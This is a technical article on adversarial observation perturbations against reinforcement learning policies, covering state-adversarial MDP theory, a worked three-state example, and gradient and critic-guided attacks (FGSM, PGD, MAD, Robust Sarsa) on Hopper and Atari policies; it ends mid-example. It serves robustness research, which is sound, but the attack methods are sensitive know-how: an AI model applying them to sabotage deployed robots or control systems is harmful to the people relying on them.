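# Worst-case perturbations and adversarial retraining of reinforcement learning policies

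## What a reinforcement learning policy is and how it can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and a new observation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that later actions earn more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function from what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. Today this function is nearly always a neural network. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list driving, robot control, network security and power grids as areas where people want to use such policies and where failures would have serious consequences.

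Policies built from neural networks share a well-documented weakness of those networks. An attacker can choose a change to the input that a person would not notice but that completely alters the output. This may cause a policy to lose a game or a robot to fall over. The usual remedy is to search for the most damaging changes and then train the policy to withstand them.

### States, rewards and returns

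The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and gives the agent the reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the transition probability depends only on the current state and action.

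Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a convenient example because much of the research on attacked policies uses it. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the reference page for the simulation, an observation consists of 11 numbers (height, joint angles, velocities) and an action consists of three torques between −1 and 1, one per hinge. An episode lasts at most 1000 steps. The reward at each step is a bonus for staying upright, plus a term for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Gym Library gives the same formula for Walker2d, a similar two-legged robot. In MushroomRL's source code for Hopper, the bonus for staying upright is 1, and the robot counts as fallen once its height drops below 0.7 or its torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees.

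The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. With discounting it becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so at γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Training algorithms typically maximize the discounted sum, but experimenters typically report the undiscounted one. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode collects 1000 from the bonus alone, and the rest of its return comes from its speed.

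Two value functions describe how good a situation is under a given policy π. V(s) is the expected return from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Each follows from the other:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

For a hopper in mid-air, Q is high for torques that bring the foot under the torso and low for torques that lead to a fall half a second later, even though the immediate rewards hardly differ. To lower the return, an adversary therefore has to steer the policy towards actions with low Q rather than just change the action by a large amount, which may do no harm.

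### How training produces a policy

For tasks with a short list of possible actions, the classic method is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained on video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). The network takes the screen as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training moves the estimate for the action taken towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where Q comes from an earlier version of the same network and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The training examples are drawn at random from a memory of past transitions. After training, the policy takes the action with the largest Q-value. It is therefore deterministic, and its action changes abruptly if a small change in the input gives the second-best action the largest Q-value.

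A DQN needs a separate output for every action, which does not fit Hopper, whose torques vary continuously. The common choice there is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the agent draws its torques from that distribution. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues it was a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. A second network estimates V. Comparing the rewards that followed an action with this estimate gives the advantage Â, a measure of how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

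min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Â )

where ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With c = 0.2, the setting that scored best in the original tests, an update gains nothing by pushing this ratio beyond 20 percent in the favourable direction. (The original paper writes ε for c; here ε stands only for the adversary's budget.) The method is still current. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the same objective as its background.

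PPO learns V, not Q, so an adversary must find out which action is worst some other way. Finding out how the network reacts to its input is easier, because DQN and PPO networks are both differentiable. Anyone who has the weights can compute how a small change in each input number affects the output.

### The Atari and MuJoCo test environments

Nearly all experiments on attacked policies use two families of tasks. The first is Atari 2600 games, which have discrete actions, between 4 and 18 in the games Mnih and colleagues used. The raw screen is a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. They converted it to grey, shrank it to 84 × 84 and stacked it with the previous three frames to show motion, so the network receives 28,224 numbers at a time.

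The continuous tasks, which include Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, run in the physics engine MuJoCo. In the versions that EnvPool documents, HalfCheetah has 17 readings and 6 torques, and Ant has 27 readings and 8 torques. Humanoid is the largest of the group, with 348 readings and 17 torques in Gymnasium's version. Older versions differ. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used 111 readings for Ant and 376 for Humanoid, so scores reported under the same name in different years may be for different tasks.

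### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2014. A linear function shows why small changes can suffice. If every input to g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each term is tiny, but an Atari screen contributes 28,224 of them, so the total can be large. Many deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly over regions large enough for the same argument to apply.

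"Slightly" needs a definition. Zhang and colleagues write B(s) for the perturbation set, the set of observations that the adversary may substitute when the true state is s. In principle it can be any set, such as all readings within a sensor's known error. In most experiments it is

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The maximum norm ‖·‖∞ of a change is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the adversary may change every input number at once, each by at most the budget ε. The budget resets at every time step.

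An 8-bit image stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. When these values are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, adjacent shades differ by 1/255, or about 0.004, so a budget of ε = 1/255 lets the adversary make each pixel one shade lighter or darker. MuJoCo readings come in different units, and experimenters usually normalize them by subtracting each reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation. On that scale, ε = 0.075 is 7.5 percent of a reading's standard deviation. If a knee's angular velocity had a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, the adversary could misreport it by up to 0.15 radians per second.

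Random noise within such budgets is mostly harmless, but an adversary with the same budget can make a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues measured a clean return (the return without an adversary) of about 3168 for an ordinary PPO hopper. Random noise with ε = 0.075 lowered it to 2915, and the strongest of their five attacks, with the same budget, lowered it to 734. That is less than the bonus for staying upright through one full episode, so the robot must usually have fallen early. On Atari, an attack with ε = 1/255 lowered the score of their unprotected DQN policy for Pong from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst.

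The budget ε is a modelling choice that varies by task. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.2 on Ant. A return measured under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ε and the environment.

### What the adversary knows and where it acts

A white-box adversary has the policy's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through the network. A black-box adversary may feed inputs to the policy and record the outputs, or train a substitute policy and attack it to find perturbations that may also work on the original. Schott and colleagues also count adversaries trained by reinforcement learning as black-box, provided they learn only from interaction with the policy. Access is thus a poor guide to strength, since a learned adversary can plan over a whole episode, which an attack using a single gradient at one time step cannot do. White-box tests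 still suit developers, who have the weights of their own policies and want to know how badly those policies can fail.

Where an adversary attacks matters as much as what access it has. When an adversary perturbs observations, Hopper's policy receives a false knee angle, but the perturbation does not move the knee itself. Zhang and colleagues formalize this case as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The false reading can do harm only by changing the policy's action.

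Action perturbations change the action after the policy has chosen it. For example, the policy commands a torque of 0.4 and the motor delivers 0.3. Changes in dynamics, such as a heavier torso or a more slippery floor than in training, alter the effect of an action, so a torque that worked in training may no longer produce the intended movement. In both cases the policy observes the true state but cannot prevent the disturbance.

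A hostile opponent is a second agent in the same environment. It affects the first agent only through moves that the rules allow, so it needs none of these powers. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against a fixed policy. The misleading observations came from the opponent's behaviour, so a budget ε on changes to the input numbers does not describe this threat.

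All these adversaries act on a finished policy, whose weights no longer change. In poisoning, the adversary falsifies observations or rewards during training so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour, as in Behzadan and Munir's 2017 attack on DQN. Rewards are a sensible target only during training, because a finished policy does not use them. Not all papers classify attacks this way. Xu and colleagues list Gleave's adversary among training-time attacks, although the policy under attack had finished training and only the adversary was still learning. Retraining for robustness also puts perturbed observations into the training data, but the developer controls them and uses them to improve the policy.

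### From image classifiers to Atari policies

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied adversarial examples, first used against classifiers, to trained policies. It was not obvious that the methods would work there. A classifier learns from a fixed dataset, whereas a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, and two policies for the same game may rely on different features, so perturbations computed for one might have failed against the other.

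Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO and A3C, like PPO, learn a distribution over actions directly. For each game and method, they trained five policies from different random initializations, kept up to three of the best, and averaged returns over ten episodes.

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which applies the linear argument above to the gradient of a classifier's loss. Computing that loss requires a correct label, which a game screen does not have. They assumed that a well-trained policy is usually right, so they used its preferred action as the label and changed the pixels to make that action less likely. DQN chooses the action with the largest Q-value, and this choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. For the attack only, they therefore passed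 the Q-values through a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities.

In many cases a budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. This is about a quarter of one shade of brightness, so the attacked screen would be identical to the original if saved as an 8-bit image. The result shows how strikingly sensitive the networks are, but it is less important as a practical threat because the adversary would have to change the pixel values after the camera has produced the image. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget on the total change over all pixels, which lets the adversary alter a few pixels a lot. At equal ε, this budget did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

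DQN policies were more vulnerable than the others, especially under the maximum norm. Perturbations computed for one policy also worked on others trained by the same method and, to a lesser degree, on policies trained by a different method, so keeping the weights secret offered only partial protection. All these drops probably understate the danger, because the attack tried only to change the current action and ignored the effect on the rest of the game.

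Huang and colleagues left defence to later work and suggested two routes, detecting perturbed inputs at run time or adding them to the training data. The second grew into what Schott and colleagues call the most used defence. In its general form it seeks the policy π that solves

max over π, min over ν, of J(π, ν)

where ν is an adversary confined to the perturbation set and J is the expected return when the two meet. In practice developers split the problem in two. They hold the policy fixed and search for the perturbations that lower its return most, then train the policy to earn more under those perturbations, and often they repeat the cycle. Neither half requires anyone to understand how the network arrives at its actions; gradients and returns are enough. But the search has to succeed for the retraining to be worth much, and it is harder than for a classifier. An adversary alters an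 image once. It can alter a hopper's readings 1000 times in an episode, and each mistaken torque changes the state in which the next one will act.

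## What the worst case means when decisions come in sequence

The most damaging false reading at step 200 of a Hopper episode may not reduce the reward until the robot falls at step 230. A useful definition of the worst case has to count that later loss. Zhang and colleagues gave such a definition in 2020, and later work builds on it.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, the perturbation set B(s) for every state s. The adversary is a function ν that assigns to each true state s an observation ν(s) from B(s). A time step runs as follows:

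1. The environment is in state s, which the adversary knows.
2. The adversary passes ν(s) to the policy.
3. The agent draws an action a from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays the reward R(s, a, s′).

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary ν is a deterministic function of the current state and does not change over time. Many attacks on trained networks fit this description, because with fixed weights the same input produces the same perturbation. If the policy π and ν are both fixed, they combine into a single memoryless policy π(a | ν(s)), and its value V(s; π, ν) satisfies the usual Bellman equation with ν(s) in place of s inside π (their Theorem 1).

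With μ(s) for the probability that an episode starts in s, the max-min objective introduced earlier becomes

max over π, min over ν, of Σₛ μ(s) V(s; π, ν)

The order matters. The developer commits to a policy first, and the adversary chooses ν with full knowledge of it.

### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

Consider the inner half of the problem, with π held fixed. Let W(s) be the lowest value of V(s; π, ν) that any permitted adversary can bring about from state s. By Theorem 2 of Zhang and colleagues, W satisfies

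W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ W(s′) ]

The minimum is over one observation at a time, but the term γW(s′) accounts for the discounted worst-case return from the next state onward. An adversary that follows this equation will therefore let the policy collect a good reward now if doing so leads to a worse state later.

The right-hand side is an operator L that turns any guess V at the values into a new guess LV. It is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Let V₁ and V₂ be two guesses, and let s be a state where LV₁(s) is larger than LV₂(s). Let ŝ be the observation that attains the minimum for V₂ at s. It may not attain the minimum for V₁, so the sum for V₁ at ŝ is at least LV₁(s). The gap LV₁(s) − LV₂(s) is therefore no larger than the difference between the two sums at ŝ. The rewards cancel, leaving γ times a weighted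 average of V₁(s′) − V₂(s′), which cannot exceed γ times the largest gap between the guesses.

Each application of L thus multiplies the largest gap by at most γ. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, L has exactly one fixed point, W, and applying L repeatedly converges to W from any starting guess. At γ = 0.99, about 460 applications cut the initial error to a hundredth. The algorithm starts from zero, tries every ŝ in B(s) for every state, keeps the lowest result and repeats. It needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Hopper's states cannot be listed because its readings are continuous, so attacks on Hopper can only approximate W.

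A single adversary attains W from every state without needing memory or randomness. This is because a fixed policy is part of the environment from the adversary's point of view, so finding the best attack means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The developer's problem is harder because the policy never receives the true state.

### A three-state example

Zhang and colleagues give an example in their appendix that is small enough to solve by hand. It has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. Action A1 keeps the agent in its current state, and A2 moves it to the next one.

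| True state | A1 (stay) | A2 (move on) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | reward 0 | to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | reward 1 | to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | reward 1 | to S1, reward 0 |

Some transitions in the appendix contradict the values computed there, so the table gives the rules that reproduce those values. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may present any of the three states as any other.

Without an adversary, the best policy moves on in S1 and stays in S2 and S3. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from every state. If an adversary reports S1 as S2, and both S2 and S3 as S1, the same policy stays in S1 and moves on in S2 and S3. Moving on from S3 takes it to S1, where it remains. It earns 0 at every step, so its value is 0 from every state.

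A policy that ignores its observation and flips a fair coin between A1 and A2 earns 0.5 per step on average, whatever the state. Its value is 50 everywhere, with or without the adversary, because no false report can change what it does. (Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 5, a bound on lost value, generalizes this: a policy whose action probabilities barely move within the perturbation set can lose only a limited amount.)

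There are eight deterministic memoryless policies. Six use both actions, and the adversary reduces the value of each to 0 by always showing an observation that triggers the wrong action. The other two always take the same action. Always staying is worth 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3. Always moving on earns a reward only on leaving S1, once every three steps, and is worth about 33.7, 33.0 and 33.3 from the three states. Each is worse than the coin flip from at least one state.

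That proves Theorem 3: an SA-MDP can have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy matches in all states. This never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process, but it can happen without an adversary when observations are incomplete. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) includes a maze in which the agent senses only its immediate surroundings and every deterministic memoryless policy fails. In both cases, states that require different actions can produce the same observation, so a policy that always responds to that observation with the same action is wrong in some of them.

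### Why no policy is best from every state

Zhang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one whose worst-case value is at least as high as that of any other policy from every state. By their Theorem 4, such a policy need not exist, even among stochastic policies. The proof uses the same three states. Always-stay has a worst-case value of 100 from S2 and S3, so an optimal policy would have to match that. To do so, it must stay with certainty on every observation the adversary can show in those states, including "S1". But then it also stays in the real S1 and earns nothing, while the coin flip earns 50.

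The conflict is gradual, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a policy stays with different probabilities on different observations. The adversary can show it the same observation for ever, so it does no better from any state than a policy that uses one of those probabilities throughout. The only candidates worth comparing are therefore policies that stay with a constant probability q. Solving the Bellman equations for several values of q gives:

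| Probability of staying, q | Value from S1 | from S2 | from S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The coin flip is a poor choice, since q = 0.9 is better from all three states. Raising q above 0.9 helps an agent that starts in S2 but hurts one that starts in S1.

A developer can settle which policy is most robust by specifying how often each starting state occurs. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that with finitely many states and actions, some memoryless policy always maximizes the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. Their proof covers several agents, each with its own adversary, and so includes the single-agent case. In the three-state example, if all starts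 are equally likely, the average is 100(1 + q)/3, and always staying is best at 66.7. If every episode starts in S1, the best q is about 0.9. The max-min objective is therefore well-posed despite Theorem 4, but the theorem means that "the most robust policy" is an incomplete description until someone fixes the starting distribution, and that a policy tuned for one distribution may be worthless under another.

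The 2020 paper left open whether a policy with memory could escape the conflict. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) argues that it cannot. The argument uses the same three states and lets the policy remember all past observations and actions. To earn anything from S1 when the adversary reports honestly, the policy must move on with positive probability after some run of "S1" reports. If the episode starts in S3 instead, the adversary can forge the same run. The policy then leaves S3 with positive probability and falls short of the 100 it would have earned by always staying.

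The forgery works because the agent in this model does not observe its rewards. If it did, it could tell S1 from the other two states by staying once, and a policy could guarantee 99 from S1 and 100 elsewhere. The assumption is reasonable because a finished policy usually receives no reward signal.

### A fixed adversary and the value of memory

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if the adversary is fixed instead, finding the best policy against it is a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the agent never receives the state s itself, only an observation o that occurs with a fixed probability O(o | s). Here O is the adversary's rule for choosing reports.

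How much this hurts depends on the rule. If every true state has its own distinct false report, no information is lost and the policy only has to learn which report stands for which state, as Han and colleagues point out. Even a rule that merges states can be harmless. The adversary described above, which ruined the best three-state policy, reports S1 as "S2" and the other two states as "S1". A policy that moves on when it receives "S2" and stays when it receives "S1" earns the full 100 against it. But this policy still uses both actions, so a new adversary can reduce it to 0 again. Success against one fixed adversary is therefore no evidence of a good worst case. The full SA-MDP is also not a partially observable problem in the standard sense, because its observation probabilities change whenever the adversary responds to the policy.

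When the reports do merge states that need different actions, the current observation is not enough and the past becomes useful. The agent knows which actions it has taken, and these limit where it can be now. Suppose every episode of the three-state example starts in S1. A policy that moves on at the first step and stays ever after earns 100 against every adversary, because it does not need its observations at all. Without memory the best possible was about 61. (From S3 the same policy would earn 0, as Kaplowitz and colleagues' result leads one to expect.)

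In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the point with a gridworld. An agent moves between cells towards a target that gives a reward of +1 and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap gives −1. The policy is a table with one action per cell, computed exactly by policy iteration, with no neural network. When its observations are accurate, the agent walks straight to the target. The adversary may replace the true cell in the agent's observation with a neighbouring one, one step up, down, left or right. The best adversary steers the agent into a trap again and again, so it never reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues give the agent's reward as −∞. That can only be the undiscounted sum, because with their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 at every step forever sums to −10.

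They then held this adversary fixed and gave the resulting partially observable problem to SARSOP, a standard solver. SARSOP returned a finite-state controller, which chooses each action from its internal state and uses each new observation to select the next state. Its memory was very compact, with only eight internal states, yet it nearly eliminated the adversary's effect and earned close to the full reward. However, SARSOP had computed the controller for this particular adversary, and nobody trained a new adversary against it, so the result is not a worst-case guarantee. The experiment does show that memory can recover reward that a memoryless table loses to a particular attack, which is also why later experiments gave policies recurrent networks.

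A guarantee requires solving for the agent's and the adversary's strategies together. Kaplowitz and colleagues do this for small problems by searching for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium always exists when the starting distribution is fixed and memory is unrestricted, and the agent's strategy in it is a policy with the best possible worst-case performance. Their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the equilibrium value and stops when the bounds are close enough.

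They tried it on twelve decisions of the Atari game Freeway, each lasting 30 frames. From the game's default start, a fixed sequence of actions was already optimal, so false observations had no effect. To make observations matter, they looked for two starting screens similar enough to confuse with each other and made them equally likely. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary and about 0.759 (computed only approximately) when neither the agent nor the adversary had memory. When both had memory, it was 0.817, so memory recovered a little over half of the loss.

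In a two-step game constructed as an example, the agent's value fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory, because the adversary could then adapt its reports to the agent's first action. Giving both sides memory cannot lower a return that a memoryless policy had guaranteed, because the agent can ignore its memory, and the adversary gains nothing by remembering when it faces such a policy. The agent could therefore get 0.25 only while the rules kept the adversary from using the past.

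These computations do not scale to many steps. Adding two steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a randomly generated game with ten steps and four actions took 2200 seconds to solve. An episode of Hopper, by comparison, has 1000 steps and continuous actions.

### Fragile networks and fragile policies

The gridworld policy fails even though it is a table and uses no neural network. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish two weaknesses. The first is in the function approximator. The observation still contains what the policy needs, but the network extracts the wrong features from it, as when a few altered pixels make a Pong policy misjudge the ball's position. The second is intrinsic to the policy. Even with perfect features, it chooses the wrong action for some of the states that could have produced the observation.

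Whether a better network could remove the loss under a given budget depends on whether the perturbation sets of states with different best actions overlap. If they don't, the observation always contains enough information to choose the best action, and any loss comes from the network's errors. If they do, some observations can come from states that need different actions. A memoryless policy must respond to such an observation the same way in each of those states, so improving the network can't remove the resulting loss. The three-state example is an extreme case, since every observation can come from every state.

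In Atari games with tiny perturbation budgets, the unavoidable loss seems to be small. Zhang and colleagues think the network is probably the main source of weakness there, and the search needed to find two Freeway screens close enough to confuse also suggests this. For MuJoCo robots, the perturbation sets of neighbouring states always overlap, but the best torques for those states are often nearly equal, so the unavoidable loss may be small there too. No one has measured how much of an attacked hopper's lost return is unavoidable and how much comes from the network's weakness.

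*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) assumes that the permitted perturbations do not change the best action. Under that assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust one, so the conflict behind Theorem 4 disappears. The assumption fails in the three-state example and in the gridworld. It is more plausible for a one-shade change to an Atari screen than for a robot whose torques vary continuously.

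A trained network only approximates the optimal policy. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) examines how close the approximation has to be. If the error in the Q-values is small only on average, it can still be large in thin regions that pass close to every state, so an adversary can find a damaging perturbation everywhere. Keeping the largest error small rules this out. Ordinary training reduces an average error over the states the agent visits, which helps explain how a policy can have an excellent return without perturbations and still collapse under attack.

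### Robust Markov decision processes

An older theory with a similar name deals with changes in dynamics. In a robust Markov decision process the agent observes the true state, and the adversary, usually called nature, chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set P(s, a). The worst-case Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

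In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that if nature chooses independently for each state and action, this equation yields a deterministic memoryless policy that is best from every state. The problems in Theorems 3 and 4 don't arise because the agent knows which state it is in, so its choice in one state does not constrain its choice in another. In an SA-MDP, by contrast, the agent may receive the same observation in several states, and its policy responds to that observation the same way in each.

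The remedies also differ. A smooth policy, whose output changes only slightly when its input changes slightly, helps against false observations. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that smoothness gives no guarantee against altered dynamics, because in that case the agent observes the state correctly and acts before the disturbance occurs.

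## How worst-case observation perturbations are found

On tasks such as Hopper and the Atari games, attacks can only approximate the strongest adversary, which the Bellman equation for W defines. The earliest attacks use only the current time step and follow a gradient through the policy network. Others also estimate how much each wrong action would reduce the return. The strongest attacks train a second policy to choose perturbations that reduce the first policy's return.

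### Gradient attacks on a single time step

Suppose a policy chooses between braking and steering on the basis of three readings. Its preference for braking, Q(s, brake) − Q(s, steer), is a linear function of the readings with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. In the current state the preference is 0.25, so the policy brakes. An adversary with a maximum-norm budget does best to lower the first reading by ε, raise the second by ε and lower the third by ε. The preference becomes

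0.25 − ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.25 − 3.5ε

and turns negative once ε exceeds 0.25/3.5, or about 0.071. At ε = 0.08 the adversary flips the action every time. Uniform random noise of the same size flips it about once in 900 tries, because all three errors have to be close to their limits and in the harmful direction at once.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Huang and colleagues used on Atari policies, applies the same reasoning to a network's gradient at the current input. With a* for the action that the policy prefers in state s, and L for a loss that grows as a* becomes less likely, the perturbed observation is

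ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇L(s, a*))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the observation. This takes one pass forwards and one backwards through the network. But the gradient of a real network changes as the input moves, so a sign that is right at s may be wrong before the input reaches the edge of the perturbation set.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes the gradient along the way. Starting from x₀ = s, or from a slightly randomized copy of it, it takes N steps of size δ, typically ε/N:

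xₖ₊₁ = proj( xₖ + δ · sign(∇L(xₖ, a*)) )

The function proj returns its argument to B(s). For the maximum norm, it clips each number to within ε of its true value.

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much PGD's extra steps strengthen the attack on a PPO policy controlling Aliengo, a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. With ε = 0.025, random noise lowered the average reward per step by 1.5 percent, FGSM by 13.0 percent, 10-step PGD by 22.0 percent and 20-step PGD by 25.5 percent. On Atari, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that 10-step PGD with ε = 1/255 cut an ordinary DQN policy's score from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1308 to 56 in BankHeist. When they attacked their most robust policies with 50 steps instead of 10, the scores fell no further.

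FGSM and PGD, as described here, make the policy's preferred action unlikely without regard to which action replaces it. If the replacement is almost as good, the policy loses almost no reward. Taking more steps optimizes this objective more accurately, but it is not quite the right objective for finding the worst-case perturbation.

Some time steps also matter much more than others. In Breakout, a wrong move is easy to correct while the ball is far from the paddle. In 2017 Kos and Song limited the attack to frames where a value function exceeded a threshold, and Lin and colleagues proposed strategically timed attacks, which perturb only the states where the choice of action matters most. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both against a DQN policy for Breakout that scored about 356 without an adversary. The policy scored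 34 under FGSM on every frame, 31 under Kos and Song's method and 58 under Lin and colleagues' method. An adversary can thus skip many frames and still remove most of the score, which makes it harder to detect. In the state-adversarial setting, however, the budget resets at every step and the adversary may always leave the observation unchanged, so restricting the attack to chosen steps cannot make the worst case worse.

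### Attacks guided by a value function

To pick the most harmful replacement action, an adversary needs to know Q. In 2018 Pattanaik and colleagues took it from the critic, the network that estimates values while the policy is in training. Zhang and colleagues give the attack in this corrected form:

xₖ₊₁ = proj( xₖ − η ∇Q(s, π(xₖ)) )

Here η is a step size and the gradient is with respect to xₖ. The first argument of Q is the true state s because the robot is actually in that state. The false observation xₖ affects Q only through the action π(xₖ). The original version also used xₖ as the first argument, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful.

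By the chain rule, the gradient is the product of the derivative of the action with respect to the observation, which comes from the policy network, and the derivative of Q with respect to the action, which comes from the critic. An error in the critic therefore directs the search towards the wrong action, however accurately the adversary can control the policy's output. The critic may be inaccurate because training ended early, or because it learned only about actions close to those the policy takes. The critic is also a by-product of training, so two identical policies with different critics would appear to differ in robustness.

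PPO raises a further difficulty because it learns V instead of Q. Experimenters instead searched for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). But V(ŝ) is the value of actually being in ŝ, while the adversary needs the value of responding to ŝ when the true state is s. For example, an observation that shows a hopper leaning forward has a low V, but the small corrective torque it triggers may be harmless if the hopper is actually upright. In tests that Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, an ordinary PPO policy had higher returns under this critic attack than under random noise on both Walker2d (3424 against 3007) and HalfCheetah (5761 against 5486). The returns varied widely between episodes, so the safest conclusion is that the attack was no better than noise on these two tasks.

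The 2020 paper proposed two attacks that do without the training critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the policy's output most. For a PPO policy with mean action μ(s) and covariance matrix Σ, it solves

max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

This expression is twice the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions at s and at ŝ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to torques that the policy sets with little randomness. At ŝ = s, the expression has its minimum value of zero, and its gradient is also zero. A plain gradient search starting at s would never move, so Zhang and colleagues add random noise to every step, a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

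MAD follows from a bound on lost value, under which a policy can lose a lot of value only if its action probabilities change a lot. But a large change, such as a change in torque while the foot is off the ground, may not reduce value at all, and MAD does not distinguish such changes from harmful ones.

Their other attack, Robust Sarsa, learns a new critic for the finished policy. Anyone who can run the policy can record transitions (s, a, r, s′, a′), whose initials give Sarsa its name, and fit Q to them by minimizing

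Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γQ(s′ᵢ, a′ᵢ) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]² + λ Σᵢ max over â near aᵢ of [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

The first sum makes Q consistent with the recorded rewards. The second penalizes the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, the critic can have narrow dips that don't reflect the environment, and an adversary following its gradient would steer the policy towards a torque that only appears bad. The weight λ balances the two sums. The trained critic then replaces Q in the critic attack above.

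MAD and Robust Sarsa were clearly stronger than the earlier critic attack. On Humanoid, the critic attack did not reduce the return of a PPO policy that scored 5271 without an attack. MAD reduced it to 1140 and Robust Sarsa to 1036.

### Why attacking each step separately is not enough

Even a perfect critic would not make these attacks optimal. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and acts on accurate observations afterwards, but the adversary will perturb later observations too.

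Suppose a robot in a corridor can walk on for a reward of 1, stop for a reward of 0, or turn towards a staircase for a reward of 0.5. Walking on or stopping ends the episode. At the staircase, the policy steps back if its observation is accurate, which earns 0 and ends the episode. If the observation is false, the robot falls and receives a reward of −10. Suppose also that the adversary can trigger any of these actions.

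| Action in the corridor | Q, with accurate observations afterwards | Return if the adversary attacks again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk on | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Turn to the staircase | 0.5 | −9.5 |

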